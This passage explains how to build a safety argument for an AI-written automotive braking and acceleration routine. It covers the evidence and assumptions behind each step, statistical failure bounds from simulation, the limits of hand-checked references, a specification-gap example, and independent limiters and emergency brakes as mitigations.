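| Step | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The specification describes safe behaviour | hazard analysis, human review and trials with a whole car | the reviewers have not overlooked a hazard |
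| The reference follows the specification | a second engineer's review, hand-calculated answers and proofs of key properties | the two engineers have not misread the same requirement |
| The comparison detects wrong commands | planted faults, most of which the testbench catches | real faults are no harder to detect than planted ones |
| The test drives resemble real driving | recorded journeys, with random variations and extra tests of rare events | the recordings include the conditions that matter |
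| Mismatches are rare | a million simulated hours without one | the drives are independent, and the code has not changed |
| The routine in the car behaves like the one tested | tests and timing measurements on the car's own processor | those tests would expose faults in the compiler or the processor |

The fifth step gives a bound of three mismatches per million hours. The routine keeps values from one call to the next, so the calculation counts each simulated hour as one test, rather than each of the 180,000 calls in that hour.

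Computing time may not be the main obstacle to simulating a million hours. If the two programs and a simple traffic simulation together need one microsecond per call, a single computer finishes in 50 hours. At the same speed, 1,000 computers could simulate three billion hours in about six days. Butler and Finelli recognised that faster testing shortens the wait, but they expected that real-time systems couldn't be tested much faster than real time. A small routine on a modern computer can be. But three billion simulated hours produce a bound of 10^−9 per hour only for the simulated traffic. If the simulation leaves out a situation that real drivers meet once in 10,000 hours, running it for longer won't test the code in that situation.

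The evidence about the reference is weaker. If the engineers work out the results of 300 randomly chosen commands by hand and find no errors in the reference, the 3/*N* rule limits its failure rate to 1% of calls. That figure is far too high to support the claim on its own. Any stronger conclusion has to come from the reference's simplicity, the proofs, and its reviewers' judgement.

That judgement matters because the specification may have gaps. Suppose it doesn't state what the distance sensor reports when the road ahead is empty. The AI-written program, the engineer's program and the simulation are all built on the assumption that it reports a very large number, but the real sensor reports zero. The two programs agree in every simulated hour. On a real road with nothing ahead, both would treat the zero as an imminent collision and command hard braking. Only the first step, with its review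 and its trials in a real car, is likely to expose the mistake.

The carmaker can also make safety depend less on the routine. A separate limiter, short enough for engineers to write and prove correct, could cap the braking and acceleration the routine may request. A wrong command within the limits could still cause an accident, for example by failing to slow the car, so the carmaker would also need an independent emergency-braking system. The safety argument would then require a much lower failure rate from the limiter and emergency brakes than from the AI-written routine.
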